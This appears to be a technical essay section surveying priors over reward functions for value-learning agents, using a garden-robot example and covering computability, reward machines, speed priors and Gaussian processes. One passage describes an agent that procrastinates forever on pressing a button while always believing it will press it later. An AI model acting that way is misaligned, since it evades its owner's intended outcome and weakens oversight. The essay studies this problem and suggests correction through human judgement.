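The harm depends on an unlimited horizon. If the gardener will run for fifty years, the module with a deadline of 18,250 days agrees with the owner's module on every history that can occur. With the slower weights and no indifferent module, a weighted vote would make at most 28 mistakes. A designer who knows the horizon can therefore replace this uncomputable module with a computable one and lose little.

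### Whether human values are computable

The main defence of the restriction is that people evaluate things with their brains, and brains are presumably computable. A commenter on Demski's essay similarly argues that an agent's judgements determine its utility function, and that no real agent can think uncomputable thoughts.

A theorem in Lopez-Wild's *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* gives this defence some support. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person whose preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms acts as if she maximised the expected value of some utility function. The axioms require that she rank all gambles consistently, that mixing two gambles with the same third one doesn't reverse her preference, and that no gamble is infinitely better than another.

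Lopez-Wild adds two assumptions about the agent's preferences. Strict preferences must stay the same under small enough changes to the gambles, and for any simple gamble, a program must be able to list the ones the agent strictly prefers to it and the ones the agent likes strictly less. The utility function is then computable. A program that can consult the agent's preferences finds each gamble's utility by comparing it with mixtures of a bad gamble with utility 0 and a good gamble with utility 1, much as repeated questions narrowed down the value of birds earlier.

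However, the assumption about small changes rules out the owner's preferences about the button. Suppose she strictly prefers "pressed on day *t*", for every *t*, to a coin toss between "pressed today" and "never pressed", and strictly prefers the coin toss to the certainty of "never pressed". As *t* increases, "pressed on day *t*" agrees with "never pressed" for longer, so the two outcomes become arbitrarily close. Yet her ranking against the coin toss reverses only when there is no press at all. The theorem therefore applies to people with continuous preferences, but it can't be used to determine whether the owner is one of them.

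Another problem with the appeal to brains is that the owner judges a sentence about an infinite history and never evaluates the history itself. She hears "nobody ever presses the button" and says that this would be bad, which takes her brain a few seconds. Her response to the sentence is computable, even though the corresponding function on histories is not.

Other critics question whether the brain's judgments are the same as the person's values. One commenter imagines a computer that simulates an arbitrary program and pays out if the program halts. It seems sensible to want the payment, yet no program can determine in general which of these computers will pay. The commenter suggests that a brain may only approximate what its owner really wants. Another replies that the payment is no use to someone who dies before the program halts. This is true of money, but people can also care about what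 happens after their death. The first commenter also mentions a universe that runs on the rules of the Game of Life, where some distant pattern may eventually destroy all living things and the inhabitants could reasonably hope that this never happens.

The defence is weakest if a person's values are the conclusions she would reach after unlimited reflection. Suppose the owner thinks about slug poison year after year, with as much time and paper as she needs, and let v₁, v₂, v₃, … be her ratings at the end of each year. If her brain is computable, so is each rating. If the ratings settle on a number, that number is her value, so her module is limit computable, but it may not be computable. For example, she might approve of the poison unless she finds a sound objection, and search forever through an endless list of possible ones. The claim that no sound objection exists then has the same form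 as the claim that a program never halts.

Demski suspects that reflection has no natural end. His example is someone trying to reconcile the outlooks of a classical economist and a hippie. The two outlooks describe the world in different terms, so they can't just be averaged, and the philosophical work of combining them might continue indefinitely. A commenter replies that people simply have preferences that change over time, and that an AI should learn how they change. If that is right, or if a person's reflection stops after ten years, then the argument that her values are computable because brains are computable works, though it doesn't determine which definition of her values a designer should use.

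### Choosing from infinite menus

A computable utility function doesn't guarantee computable choices. The economist Alain Lewis studied this problem for consumers in *Recursive Rational Choice* (1981). The alternatives are bundles of goods, coded by programs that calculate the quantities. A menu is any set of bundles for which a program can decide whether a given bundle belongs to it. The consumer picks the highest-utility bundles from each menu.

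For each menu taken separately, some program can decide which items the consumer picks. Lewis calls a choice function "realizable" only if one program can decide, for any two sets, whether the second is what the consumer would pick from the first. He proves that no nontrivial choice function of this kind is realizable.

A simpler example shows why a single procedure may not exist. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 and every other plan is worth 1. Take a program and define a menu that contains "do nothing", plus plan number *n* if the program halts after exactly *n* steps. We can check whether any given plan is on the menu by running the program for that many steps. But doing nothing is the right choice only if the program never halts, so a procedure that chose correctly from every such menu would solve the halting problem.

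Lewis was extending a 1974 result by Kramer about finite automata, machines with a fixed, finite memory. Kramer's machine reads a list of alternatives and prints the best one. With infinitely many alternatives but finitely many states, the machine must treat infinitely many of them alike. All pairs drawn from that group produce outputs of the same length, *L* symbols. An alphabet of *B* symbols allows only B^L such outputs, so the machine must print the same name for two different alternatives.

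*Relatively Recursive Rational Choice* (Lewis, 1981) shows that consumers' choice functions are at least as hard to compute as the halting problem for machines that already have a halting oracle, so they are not even limit computable. The paper leaves open whether they are harder than that. Lewis continued this work in two 1985 journal articles, *On effectively computable realizations of choice functions* and *The minimum degree of recursively representable choice functions*.

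The theorem depends on infinite menus described by programs, so it doesn't affect a gardener that chooses from a written list of twenty jobs. It matters more for inferring values from behaviour, because a computable person can't choose perfectly from every such menu, even if her utility function is simple. A learner that assumes perfect planning would therefore misread some of her choices.

### Wider classes of functions

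If the owner's module might be uncomputable, we can admit a wider class of modules. The class of lower semicomputable modules includes the button module, once we rescale its rewards to 0 and 1. But as described earlier, this class lacks the opposites of some of its members, so it excludes the module of an owner who hopes the pond *never* dries out.

Some of Demski's commenters went through the same steps. One proposed a weaker condition than computability, under which a program only has to confirm good news eventually. Another pointed out that a halting program could equally signal bad news, and suggested limit computability. The limit-computable values include the wish about the pond and the end point of the owner's reflection, if there is one. But no program can list exactly the programs whose guesses settle. The designer could instead admit every guessing program and use the highest value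 to which its guesses keep returning, but in general even a halting oracle can't compute that value.

Adding the true module to the class doesn't mean the gardener will learn it. In the earlier example, the button module and the indifferent module agree on every history with a press, so observed rewards never change the odds between them. The gardener needs another kind of evidence, such as the owner saying that never pressing the button would be terrible.

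**Reflective oracles** widen the class for a different purpose. If a machine asks an oracle whether it is about to print 1, and then prints the opposite of the answer, any definite answer is wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this problem by answering at random in borderline cases. When asked whether a machine prints 1 with probability greater than *p*, it must answer yes if that is so, and no if the machine prints 0 with probability greater than 1 − *p*. Otherwise it may answer at random. For this machine and *p* = ½, the oracle answers yes half the time. The machine then prints 1 with probability exactly ½, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

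Leike uses a reflective oracle to solve the grain of truth problem from game theory. Agents that learn about each other need priors that give positive weight to each other's actual policies. This is difficult because a Bayesian agent is usually more complex than anything in its own hypothesis class. The class of everything computable with a reflective oracle includes all computable environments and the Bayesian agents that use that class as their hypotheses.

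Leike shows that a limit computable version of this class exists. He also studies agents that use Thompson sampling, which repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random according to its posterior weight and act on it for a while. In any unknown computable environment with several agents, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no agent could gain more than a small amount by changing only its own policy.

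A value learner faces the same difficulty if its owner thinks about what it will do. Suppose she leaves the hoe out because she expects the gardener to weed. Her behaviour depends on the gardener's policy, which depends on its model of her. If that policy is uncomputable, a class of computable planners may not include an owner who predicts it correctly.

Meulemans and colleagues extend the approach to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. If the prior includes the truth, these agents converge to an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to that agent's beliefs. An agent can believe that its choice is linked to the choices of similar agents. For example, two identical copies in a prisoner's dilemma can cooperate because each takes its own choice as evidence of what the other will do.

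These results are about environments and policies, but one could apply the device to reward modules by using a machine's probability of printing 1 as the reward. The oracle's answers could supply a reward even when a machine never prints anything, so the list of all machines would also be a list of modules. Swapping 0 and 1 would give each module its opposite. But the rewards supplied when a machine never prints would be arbitrary. If a machine is meant to return 1 only for halting programs, the oracle might also assign 1 to a program that runs forever. The machines also read only finitely many turns, so the list would still not include the button module.

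| Class (each includes every computable module with rewards from 0 to 1) | "Pressed at some point" | "Never pressed" | Can a program list the class? | What the agent can find out about a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computable | no | no | no | its value to any precision |
| Lower semicomputable | yes | no | yes | a lower bound |
| Limit computable | yes | yes | no | a guess that eventually settles |
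| Computable with a reflective oracle | no | no | yes | its value to any precision, given the oracle |

### Utility attached to propositions

Demski prefers to give up functions on complete histories altogether. He starts from a version of decision theory by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which both probability and utility belong to propositions, such as "the gardener plants currants". A proposition can always be divided into more detailed ones, so nobody ever has to describe a complete world. If *E* and *A* are propositions, their utilities must satisfy

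$$U(E) = \frac{U(E \wedge A)\,P(E \wedge A) + U(E \wedge \neg A)\,P(E \wedge \neg A)}{P(E)}$$

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Let *E* be "the gardener doesn't press the button today" and *A* be "it presses the button later". If "not today but later" has probability 0.6 and utility 10, and "never" has probability 0.2 and utility −10, then U(E) = (6 − 2)/0.8 = 5. "Never" is one proposition with one number attached, so no program has to read an endless history to evaluate it.

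Taking expected values converts any ordinary utility function with a probability distribution to this form. Demski has heard that the reverse conversion is possible only by methods that don't give an explicit construction. He therefore thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker approach allows more computable agents, though he acknowledges he hasn't proved it. The numbers can still be uncomputable, as in the process based on Ω. The reviewer adds that a complete theory would have to specify the language of the propositions and how the agent revises their utilities.

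Another worry among some commenters is that the theory seems to build in evidential decision theory, the kind of reasoning that makes the two copies cooperate, because it evaluates an action by how good things would be if the agent learned that it had acted that way. But Demski points out that James Joyce, a leading defender of the rival causal theory, also favours Jeffrey and Bolker's framework.

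Utilities of propositions mix a person's values with her beliefs, which is the larger problem for a value learner. Suppose the owner believes slug poison has a 5% chance of killing the hedgehogs. She assigns a utility of 8 to using it if they survive and −50 if they die, so her utility for "use slug poison" is 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 50 = 5.1. If the gardener knows that the real chance is 60%, the same values give 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 50 = −26.8. A gardener that copied her figure of 5.1 would use the poison and harm the animals she wants to protect. To avoid this, the gardener has to learn her utilities for more detailed propositions and combine them with its own probabilities. A reward module on histories already keeps her values separate from her beliefs.

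Demski's preferred version uses **logical induction**, a method of assigning probabilities to statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Simple programs trade shares in statements on a market, and the price of each share serves as the statement's probability. Demski adds shares in utility, whose price serves as the expected utility. The prices may change in any way that no trader can easily exploit for guaranteed profit. Any rewards people give the agent can be payouts on the utility shares. Without payouts, the shares still settle on a price, as collectors' items do.

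Such an agent needs no utility function or list of modules, and its values can keep changing as it reflects. But it is not guaranteed to be right about questions that no program can decide. As one commenter explains, the price for a program that halts eventually becomes correct, while the price for one that never halts settles, possibly on the wrong value.

The agent can therefore still put off pressing the button forever if waiting has some benefit. Each day it examines its own reasoning as well as it can and concludes that it will probably press the button later. Demski compares this to believing in nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary whole number but don't contradict the usual axioms of arithmetic. The agent's belief is coherent in the same way, and no finite number of days without a press can disprove it.

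Demski counts this as an alignment problem and asks what feedback could prevent it. No foolproof test can detect that an agent will procrastinate forever, so he would rely on human judgement. If the owner sees forty idle days and tells the gardener to press the button now, a well-designed learner should treat that as evidence about her values. She can decide that she has waited long enough without proving that the gardener would never have pressed it.

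## Narrower classes and priors not built on programs

Value learners that people have built and run consider far fewer modules than the set of all programs contains. Their designers choose a form for the reward, such as a weighted sum of a few measurements. This excludes every value that doesn't fit the form, but it lets the learner calculate, or at least approximate, a posterior on an ordinary computer.

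### A finite list

The gardener's three modules were a finite list. For such a list, any positive weights that sum to one can serve as a prior, and each update requires one likelihood per module. If the list holds 1,000 equally weighted modules, one of them is right, and the owner reports her rewards truthfully, a weighted vote makes at most nine mistakes. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) similarly argues that an investor with 1,000 commercial programs for predicting the stock market should get rich by using a weighted sum of their predictions if just one program is close to the truth, even without knowing which.

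If no module on the list is right, the learner can still become certain of one. Suppose the owner wants a quiet place to read, which isn't on the list, and digs in compost every other Saturday for the exercise. Over two Saturdays, Harvest and Lawn each give her behaviour a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while Wildlife gives it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. After twenty Saturdays the gardener is more than 99.9% sure of Wildlife, only because it predicts her behaviour better than the other modules do.

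### Weights on fixed features

A designer who can't list the owner's possible goals may still be able to list the things she might care about, such as the weight of the vegetables, the number of bird species and the area of mown grass. These measurements are called features. If φᵢ(s) is the value of feature *i* in state *s*, the reward is

$$R(s) = w_1\varphi_1(s) + w_2\varphi_2(s) + \cdots + w_d\varphi_d(s)$$

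and the learner has to find the weights w₁ to w_d. (These weights say how much the owner cares about each feature. They are not probabilities.)

The standard way to infer them from behaviour goes back to 2007, when Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. In a recent version, *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026), the prior draws weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the person follows the exponential model of choice in each state *s*:

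$$P(a \mid s, w) \propto e^{\beta Q_w(s,a)}$$

Here Q_w(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after doing *a*, and β measures how reliably she picks the better action.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the probabilities of how the world responds to each action cancel in Bayes' rule because they are the same under every reward function. The learner still needs them to compute Q. Except in a few special cases, the posterior has no exact formula.

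The usual substitute is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the possible weights. At each step the learner proposes a change and compares the posterior density at the new and old points. It accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The comparison needs only the ratio of the two densities, so the learner never has to calculate the denominator in Bayes' rule.

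However, every new set of weights requires solving a new planning problem. In the 2026 experiment, each calculation of Q took 100 rounds of updating the value of every state. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced a method that needs less computation. It samples possible values of Q instead and computes the rewards from them, which is easy because the reward for an action is its Q-value minus the discounted value of what follows.

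*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an idea of how much computation this takes. Its learner chooses the situations in which an expert demonstrates what to do. In every round, it reruns the walk from scratch on all the demonstrations so far, with 100 warm-up steps and then 200, 500 or 1,000 more, depending on the environment. The experimenters also tried variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, but found its uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing the next demonstration.

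Several people may use the same garden. The 2026 experiment allows for this with a **Dirichlet process**, a prior that groups demonstrations by the weights behind them without fixing the number of groups. After *n* demonstrations, the next one starts a new group with probability α/(n + α). Otherwise it joins an existing group, with probability proportional to the group's size. The designer chooses α. With α = 1, the tenth demonstration has a one in ten chance of starting a new group.

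Someone also has to choose the features. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) start from a list of named values and learn both how to measure each value and how much weight each person gives it. They tested the method on a simulation of firefighters and on route choice in a road network inspired by Shanghai's, where correlations among the values made the weights harder to learn. The weights would also be hard to learn in a garden where vegetables and birds always increased together, because the owner's choices would reveal only the sum of the two weights.

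A weighted sum can't express a wish for a combination. Suppose the owner gives 1 to a garden with both vegetables and birds, and 0 to any other garden. To match the gardens with only one of the two, both weights have to be 0, and then the garden with both also gets 0. The designer can add a feature for "both", but 20 yes/no features have over a million combinations, and a learner with a separate weight for each combination is using a lookup table again.

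### Rewards for the current turn

Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on what happens in the current turn, and values a history by the discounted sum of its rewards. A designer can give each state-action pair its own reward, with an independent normal prior. The update is then the same as for feature weights, since each pair acts as a separate feature.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which preferences fit this form. They start with a person's preferences between gambles on finite histories. The preferences must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which guarantee a utility function *u*, and one more axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. If t·A is the history *A* with turn *t* added at the front, the new axiom amounts to

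$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl(u(A) - u(B)\bigr)$$

for some γ(t) between 0 and 1. An opening turn may shrink the difference between two continuations, but it can't reverse it, and it must shrink all such differences by the same factor.

Let *B* be the empty history, with utility 0, and let r(t) be the utility of turn *t* on its own. Then the equation becomes u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), which is a discounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues prove that the axioms are sufficient and necessary for this form.

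Without the extra axiom, an agent could still receive a reward every turn, equal to the increase in utility since the previous turn. But as Bowling and colleagues point out, that reward depends on the whole history, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give examples of tasks that no Markov reward expresses. One is "always move in the same direction", whichever direction that is. Another requires a different action in each of two states. In the garden, suppose the owner wants tomatoes in one bed and beans in the other, and doesn't mind which goes where. The gardener plants the first bed and then the second. If the state records only which bed the gardener is at, the rewards are r₁ for the first bed and r₂ for the second (after discounting). The two good plans have a combined value of

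$$[r_1(T) + r_2(B)] + [r_1(B) + r_2(T)]$$

The rewards for the two bad plans, all tomatoes and all beans, add up to the same four terms as those for the two good plans, so no choice of rewards can make both good plans better than both bad ones. The preference breaks the extra axiom because the better crop for the second bed is whichever one is not in the first.

Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a Markov reward for a task or reports that none exists. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend on how often the policy reaches each state. The task therefore becomes a list of linear inequalities, which standard software can solve. In one experiment, mostly with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no Markov reward.

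They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. This matters for a value learner, which may infer rewards in one environment and use them in another.

Some goals fit no reward module, whether Markov or not. Bowling and colleagues give the example of goals that constrain an average. Suppose the owner wants the largest expected harvest that uses at most ten barrels of water on average. Beans yield 6 and use ten barrels, while tomatoes yield 10 and use twelve, so she chooses beans. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether she plants her chosen crop or leaves the bed empty, which yields nothing and uses four barrels. Tomatoes then use eight barrels on average and yield 5, and beans use seven and yield 3, so she chooses tomatoes. Mixing each crop with the same third option reverses her preference, which violates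 von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. A limit on the water used in each season would not cause this problem.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that rewards can't encode goals that are incomparable or incommensurable. If the owner can't rank saving an old apple tree against saving a rare orchid, and doesn't regard them as equal, any two numbers the gardener assigns to them will misrepresent her preferences.

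### Reward machines

The gardener can handle the tomatoes and beans if it remembers what it planted first. A reward machine, which has a finite number of internal states, provides this memory. Here it needs three states: nothing planted yet, tomatoes in the first bed, and beans in the first bed. It gives a reward of 1 when the second crop differs from the first. A Markov reward is a reward machine with only one internal state.

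A prior over these machines is easy to compute. For each internal state and each event, a machine specifies the next state and the reward. There are (km)^(ke) machines with *k* states, *e* events and *m* possible rewards. The designer can divide a total weight of 2⁻ᵏ equally among the machines with *k* states. With two events and rewards of 0 or 1, there are 46,656 machines with three states, each with a weight of about 1 in 373,000. A gardener that sees every reward and predicts by weighted vote makes at most 18 mistakes before it has learned the right one.

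The machines always return a reward, so the learner doesn't have to handle programs that never halt. But their number grows very quickly. There are about 10⁶⁵ machines with ten states and five events, too many to try one by one. If the gardener must infer the machine from behaviour, it has to plan over every combination of garden state and machine state, so a ten-state machine makes the planning problem ten times larger.

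Reward machines can't count without limit. Suppose the owner wants as many currant bushes as apple trees, whatever the number. A machine with *k* states must be in the same state after two different numbers of bushes between 0 and *k*. If the gardener then plants as many trees as one of those two numbers, the machine gives the same reward in both cases, although the owner is satisfied in only one. If the garden has room for at most fifty of each, a large enough machine can compare the two numbers.

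### Small programming languages

A designer can also write a small language for rewards and use its grammar to give each program a probability. Suppose an expression is one of three features, with probability 0.2 each, the sum of two expressions, with probability 0.2, or the minimum of two expressions, with probability 0.2. Each expression then directly contains 0.8 further expressions on average. Because this average is less than one, the process of generating an expression ends with probability one, so the probabilities of all finished expressions add up to one.

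With yes/no features, the expression min(vegetables, birds) describes the owner who wants both. Its weight is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so a weighted vote makes at most six mistakes if the expression is right. This language cannot express that sowing should come before watering. A richer language might, but it would still leave out some computable modules if all its programs halt.

Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, suggests modeling the environment in an ordinary programming language with fixed-size arrays, no recursive functions and a source of random numbers. The same language could also describe rewards. Its programs have finite memory, which makes the halting problem solvable for them. A program that uses no random numbers and has *b* bits of memory, including its place in the code, has at most 2ᵇ configurations. If it runs for more steps than that, it has repeated a configuration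 and will loop forever.

**Language models** that write code can also serve as priors. Given a description of what the owner wants, the model assigns a probability to each piece of a reward program based on the pieces before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole program. This probability depends on what people usually write as well as on length, so a long program made of familiar parts can have more weight than a short, strange one. To update this prior, a learner could sample 1,000 programs, remove those that crash or run too long, and reweight the rest by how well they fit the evidence.

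The sample may not include the right program. If that program's probability is one in a million, a sample of 1,000 programs will include it only about one time in a thousand, and reweighting can't add it later. The learner is most likely to miss the right program when the owner has unusual wishes that are hard to put into words.

### Penalising slow programs

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed a prior that favours fast programs as well as short ones. He assumes that a machine with limited resources produced the data, and he requires that everything no program can compute within time *t* have a total prior probability that is at most inversely proportional to *t*. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define a simpler version:

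$$S(x) = \sum_{p \text{ prints } x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps that program *p* takes to print the string *x*. Doubling the running time reduces a program's weight as much as adding one bit to its length. This version meets Schmidhuber's requirement, because the formula divides the weight of every slow program by more than *t*, and the undivided weights add up to at most one. Schmidhuber's own prior is the same, up to a constant factor, except that it counts the program's length twice.

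Filan and colleagues prove that when a program can compute the sequence in polynomial time, the number of errors either prior makes grows at most logarithmically with the sequence's length. Polynomial time means that the program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. The total number of errors stays finite for Solomonoff's prior, but that prior is not computable. For random sequences, they prove a bound only for their own version. Its total loss over *n* predictions exceeds that of a predictor that knows the true probabilities by at most about √(n log n).

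| Time to approximate the prior | In the worst case | On sequences computable in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's version | exponential | polynomial |
| Filan and colleagues' version | doubly exponential | exponential |

Neither prior is computable in polynomial time in general. If one were, the diagonal argument that works against every computable predictor would produce a polynomial-time computable sequence on which the prior's predictions are always wrong.

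A speed prior over reward modules can give too little weight to values that are simple to state but slow to evaluate. Suppose the owner has twenty crops for twenty beds and wants the layout with the highest yield. Her module returns 1 for a layout if no other would yield more. A short program can check this by trying all 2.4 × 10¹⁸ (about 2⁶¹) layouts. A second module returns 1 if no swap of two crops would yield more, which takes only 190 comparisons to check. If the programs are equally long and each comparison counts as one step, the speed prior gives the second module more than 2⁵³ times as much weight as hers.

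If the owner reports her rewards, the damage is limited, because a running time of 2⁶¹ steps raises the bound on mistakes by only about 61. With a hundred beds, the bound would rise by about 525. If the gardener never sees a layout on which the two modules disagree, the odds stay at 2⁵³ to 1, and the gardener will settle for layouts that a larger rearrangement would improve. A strict time limit is worse, because it can exclude the owner's module.

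Schmidhuber's justification also seems weaker for values than for data. Some process had to produce the owner's behaviour, so it is reasonable to expect a fast program for it. But nobody had to apply her standard to every possible layout, and she can sincerely want the best layout without being able to recognise it.

### Finding the single most probable program

Hibbard avoids uncomputability by looking for only one program. He gives a program of *n* bits a prior weight of 4⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ strings of that length, so together they weigh 2⁻ⁿ, and the total over all lengths is at most one even though the programs aren't prefix-free. He then proves that a finite computation can find the finite-memory program that best explains a finite history:

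1. One program simply lists the observations in the history. It gives them probability 1, so if it has *n* bits, its prior times its likelihood is 4⁻ⁿ.
2. A longer program has a prior below 4⁻ⁿ. Its likelihood is at most 1, so it can't do better than the list.
3. The search therefore only has to cover programs of up to *n* bits, and there are finitely many of those.

"Finite" can still mean impossible in practice. If the list takes 200 bits, there are about 3 × 10⁶⁰ programs to check.

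Hibbard's proof about models of the environment also works for reward programs if the learner has a list of reported rewards. However, predicting with only the most probable program has the same weakness as trying modules one at a time, because each mistake may eliminate only one program.

Hibbard argues that in a finite environment, agents that use the single best program are as good as those that average over all programs. That seems too optimistic for values. In the slug poison example, Harvest had 32 times the weight of a module that assigned −50 to using the poison. If that module had assigned −150 instead, the average value of using the poison would be about 5.2, less than the 6 for an ordinary season, and the gardener would not use it. A gardener that used only the most probable module would still expect 10 and use the poison.

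### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a prior over functions in which the rewards of any finite set of situations follow a joint normal distribution. The designer chooses a **kernel**, a formula for how strongly the rewards of two situations vary together. For amounts of water *x* and *x′*, in litres, one common choice is

$$k(x, x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/(2 \times 5^2)}$$

The number 5 sets how far apart two amounts can be and still have similar rewards. Suppose the prior mean is 0 and the owner reports a reward of 2 for watering a bed with 10 litres, with a normal error of variance 0.01. The expected reward of another amount *x* is then 2k(x, 10)/1.01, and its variance is 1 − k(x, 10)²/1.01.

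| Amount of water | Kernel | Expected reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 litres | 0.98 | 1.94 | 0.22 |
| 15 litres | 0.61 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 20 litres | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.99 |

The gardener learns a lot about 11 litres from one report and almost nothing about 20. Yet this prior gives every individual reward function, including the right one, a probability of zero. The prior over lookup tables with random rewards gave each table a positive probability, but a learner using it could not generalise. A learner can generalise only if its prior connects the rewards of different situations, and a kernel does that as well as a short program does.

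Feature weights with independent normal priors are a special case, in which the kernel multiplies each feature's value in one situation by its value in the other and adds up the products. Other kernels allow rewards that are not weighted sums of the features.

The relevant guarantee is **posterior consistency**. A posterior is consistent at a function *f* if, when *f* is the true function, the total probability of all functions further than ε from *f* goes to zero as the evidence grows, for every ε above zero. For example, a uniform prior over the owner's value for birds gives each exact value a probability of zero, but the learner could still estimate her value as precisely as it liked by asking more questions.

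Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that if unlimited evidence would identify the true function, the posterior is consistent for every function outside a set with prior probability zero. In a countable class where every module has positive weight, no module can belong to such a set, so the learner succeeds whichever module is correct. An uncountable class can have exceptions, but their total prior probability is zero. Countability is therefore sufficient for this kind of learning, as long as the evidence is enough to distinguish the modules, but it isn't necessary.

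A Gaussian process needs enough prior probability near the truth. With the kernel above, any band around a continuous function on a limited range has positive prior probability, however narrow the band. But the learner only gets closer to the right function, whereas with a countable class and truthful yes/no rewards it makes only a finite number of mistakes.

Gaussian processes also avoid de Blanc's problem with infinite expected values. Their rewards have no upper limit, but the probability of a reward of size *N* falls roughly like e^(−N²/2), much faster than the weight of the shortest program that prints *N*, so every situation has a finite expected reward.

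A smooth process models abrupt changes in reward poorly. If the owner objects to any slug poison, her reward drops suddenly when the amount goes from none to a trace. With the kernel above, the process treats the two amounts as nearly identical, so after reports about seasons without poison it predicts, with little uncertainty, that a trace is fine. The designer could add a separate yes/no feature for poison, but only after thinking of the problem.

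An exact update on *n* reported rewards takes roughly n³ operations, or about a billion for 1,000 reports. Learning from behaviour is harder because the probability of a person's choices isn't a Gaussian function of her rewards. The review *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) describes methods such as Markov chain Monte Carlo as important in these cases.

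### The classes compared

The guarantees in the table assume that the learner sees true rewards and that the true reward function is in the class or, for a Gaussian process, is continuous. A learner that sees only behaviour also needs a model of the owner's planner, whichever class it uses.

| Class | What it can express | Computable prior? | Guarantee | Cost of inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite list | the listed modules | yes | a fixed limit on mistakes | one likelihood per module |
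| Feature weights | weighted sums of chosen features | yes | error shrinks with varied evidence | a formula for reported rewards, sampling for behaviour |
| Rewards for the current turn | preferences that satisfy Bowling and colleagues' axioms | yes | error shrinks for the states and actions it observes | as for feature weights, with one number per state and action |
| Reward machines | tasks that need only finite memory | yes | a limit on mistakes that depends on the machine's size | search through a very fast-growing number of machines |
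| Small language whose programs all halt | whatever the language can state | yes | a limit on mistakes that depends on the program's weight | search through programs |
| Programs sampled from a language model | whatever the sample contains | yes | a limit on mistakes only if the sample contains the truth | running every sampled program |
| Most probable finite-memory program | modules that need only finite memory | yes | at most one mistake per program ranked above the truth | exhaustive search |
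| Speed prior | every computable module, with little weight on slow ones | yes | mistakes limited by length plus the logarithm of running time | exponential time or worse in general |
| Gaussian process | close approximations to continuous functions | yes | error shrinks with varied evidence | about n³ operations for *n* reported rewards |
| All computable modules, universal prior | every computable module | no | at most K(R*) mistakes | no program can do it exactly |
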